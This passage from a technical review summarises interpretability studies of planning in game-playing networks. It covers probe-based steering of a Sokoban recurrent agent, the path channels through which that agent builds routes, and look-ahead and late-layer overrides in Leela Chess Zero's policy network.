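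Extra time also improved the plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately with each additional tick. In another test, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that had a second box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. By itself, a benefit from extra computation is weak evidence of planning, as it is with larger search budgets. The link between corridor length and the time needed is more informative, because a process that works backward from the far end would produce it.

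### Steering the Sokoban agent

As with rollouts, prediction alone does not show influence, so Bush and colleagues also edited the activity. To write answer k onto a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the activity there:

new g = g + w(k)

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto the short route at every step, and wrote a direction onto the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with weights from untrained random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows success rates, with the standard deviation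 across five random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The random probes did surprisingly well on the agent's route. In the third layer, their success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of the five probes succeeded in about 70% of levels. Apparently, an arbitrary disturbance on the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it. When the researchers edited only the long route, success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes, which also suggests that the agent edits worked largely by keeping the agent off the short route.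 The box edits in the third layer are better evidence that the content of an edit matters, because random edits there almost never worked.

Such edits could also bypass the plan. Writing "left" onto the next square might directly make the agent go left, as if the researcher had edited its output. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the probes showed new routes continuing across squares the researcher had not edited.

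A further experiment tested this more directly on 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of them without extra time. In one version, the researchers edited the agent's internal plan to add only a later step into the corridor entrance. The edit did not specify the first push, but the agent often moved the box out of the way and solved the level. This worked very well in the second layer, where writing the correct push direction onto the box did no better than a random edit. If the edits had just forced the next action, the push direction should have worked better than the later step.

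### Harder levels and weaker control

Bush and colleagues steered the agent in handcrafted levels where either route led to a solution. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar DRC network on difficult standard levels. They count a plan as causally represented if a simple model, called a probe, can predict future actions from the network's activity, and if changing that activity changes the actions to match. They edit the activity to raise the probe's score for the desired answer to a chosen value, rather than adding a fixed amount.

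In the table, F1 measures how well a probe predicts, with 100 as a perfect score. The next column shows how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. For the best case, the researchers tried every alternative and counted a success if any worked, because edits that would make the level unsolvable often failed.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
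|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but edits based on it almost never worked, so choosing probes by accuracy would be a poor way to find the activity that controls behaviour.

The figure for the agent's direction may be lower than the success rates above 90% in Bush and colleagues' experiment because Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, while Bush and colleagues edited a whole route for the whole episode. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. They suspect that activity on the other squares still represented the old plan and contradicted the edit. A failed edit to one square is therefore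 weak evidence that the plan has no influence.

In the same study, six extra steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent had also learned to gain time without help, by sometimes walking in circles before an irreversible push. The decoded plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times.

### How the network builds a route

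Probes can mix activity that controls behaviour with activity that merely accompanies it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by examining the DRC network's 96 *channels* one at a time. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, one per channel. In 59 of the 96 channels, high activity marks future movement. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

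The weights between these path channels show how a route forms.

1. The network activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. One set of weights extends each path square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights allow the path to turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

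Changing the weights had the effects this account predicts. When the researchers removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

The extension weights are the closest thing in this network to a world model, because they encode where each move leads. But the strength of a route's activity does not measure how good the route is, because it doesn't reflect the extra reward lost on longer routes. Short routes usually win because they connect to a target first. In the 2024 study, the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later account partly fits this conclusion, since routes do compete, but largely over which connects to a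 target first.

To test how much the stored routes matter, the researchers erased what each path channel had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference.

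They also edited groups of channels to make the agent take a different action.

| Channels edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread to every square | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent-path channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The highest-scoring channels predict the next action almost perfectly but later actions poorly. They pass the chosen action to the output and hold no long-term plan. A researcher who looked for a plan by finding the most effective edit would select these channels, even though editing them changes the result of planning rather than the plan.

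### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with its tree search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Its *attention heads* move information between squares.

The researchers used puzzles with one winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They then applied activation patching.

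1. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They chose changes that barely affected the output of a much weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would miss them.
2. They ran Leela's network on both boards.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the changed board.
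4. They measured how far the log-odds of the winning move fell.

In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the changed square, lowered them by an average of only 0.55. The network's choice of first move therefore depends on activity at a square that matters two moves later.

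A fall of 1.88 in log odds lowers a probability from 50% to 13%, but from 95% only to about 74%. In the second case the network would still choose the same move, so a large average effect does not mean the look-ahead determined the move.

One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to an untrained copy of the network.

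### Simulation or a familiar pattern

A network can represent a future move without simulating its consequences. For example, a network trained on thousands of games in which a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate by a rook might recognise the arrangement of pieces and represent both landing squares without computing any position in between. Probes and patching could then give results similar to those from a network that does simulate the moves.

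The best evidence for something closer to simulation comes from heads that follow how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 29 "rook heads", for example, that link squares a rook can move between. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked these heads from carrying information out of its landing square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the move, but it could not use those heads to compute what the rook would attack next. In 60% of puzzles, the log-odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

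*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to lines of seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. Probes found the seventh move's landing square more often than in an untrained network, but their accuracy was low. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network compares the two lines.

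However, the mechanism depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Cruz concludes that the results can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

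The choice of puzzles also limits how far these findings apply. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, mainly because many involve sacrifices. Most effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single L12H12 connection mattered less than the head's other connections combined. The network might look ahead much less in quiet positions with several reasonable moves.

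### When the output overrides the look-ahead

Selecting only solved puzzles also excludes any case in which look-ahead finds the right move but the network plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, searched for such cases in the same network. They used a *logit lens*, which removes the contributions of all layers after a given one and passes the activity to the output stage, to see what move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

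In many puzzles, which the researchers call *forgotten puzzles*, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the right line ended in checkmate.

One of the 15 layers might rank the right move first by luck, so the researchers repeated all three earlier analyses on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Cutting the single L12H12 connection again lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

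In one forgotten puzzle, cutting that connection reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%, but the network gave another move a higher probability with or without the look-ahead. Similarly, the junction robot's rollouts change the visit counts but not the turn when it runs 50 simulations. Probes, patching and ablation can all give positive results for a plan that does not determine the action. To show that a plan does determine the action, a researcher has to count how often removing or changing the plan changes the chosen move.

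Sandmann and colleagues did this for an intermediate layer, using forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the L12H12 connection dropped the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the same information may have reached the output by other routes, or simpler preferences alone may have kept the move first.

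The network overrides the right move in its late layers. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention stage, so only the final feed-forward layer could have displaced it. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and the network replaced the right move with a quiet one in 68.3%. The researchers scored each layer's preferred moves with hand-written measures of king safety and threats, and found that the late layers shifted towards safer play.

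To test whether this preference caused the override, the researchers calculated the direction in the network's activity that increases the weight it gives to the opponent's threats, then steered the network in the opposite direction at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the share solved with random directions of the same size. With the same edit, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

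This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but weaker evidence that all the recovered moves came from look-ahead. The right moves in forgotten puzzles are mostly aggressive: 76.9% give check and 77.9% capture a piece. An edit that directly favoured aggressive moves would find many of them without any hidden calculation. The tested edit also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which can't be explained by recovering a move that an earlier layer had ranked first. Across the general puzzles, it newly solved 519 but lost 129 that the network had previously solved.

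Repeating the steering with the L12H12 connection cut would be a useful control. If the recovered moves depend on look-ahead, steering should recover fewer puzzles with the connection cut. Steering the network in quiet positions would show whether it makes the network attack when it shouldn't.

Leela's policy is trained to predict the visit counts of a tree search, and in these positions that search favors the right move over the safe one. When the researchers ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, the right move received 93.1% of visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, and the network may be applying a preference that works well in ordinary games.

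When the full engine runs with enough search, it recovers the forgotten puzzles, so explicit search can be pivotal even where the network's internal look-ahead is not. The search may not need long rollouts to do this. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose, so comparing the two positions one step ahead would usually have been enough to correct the choice.
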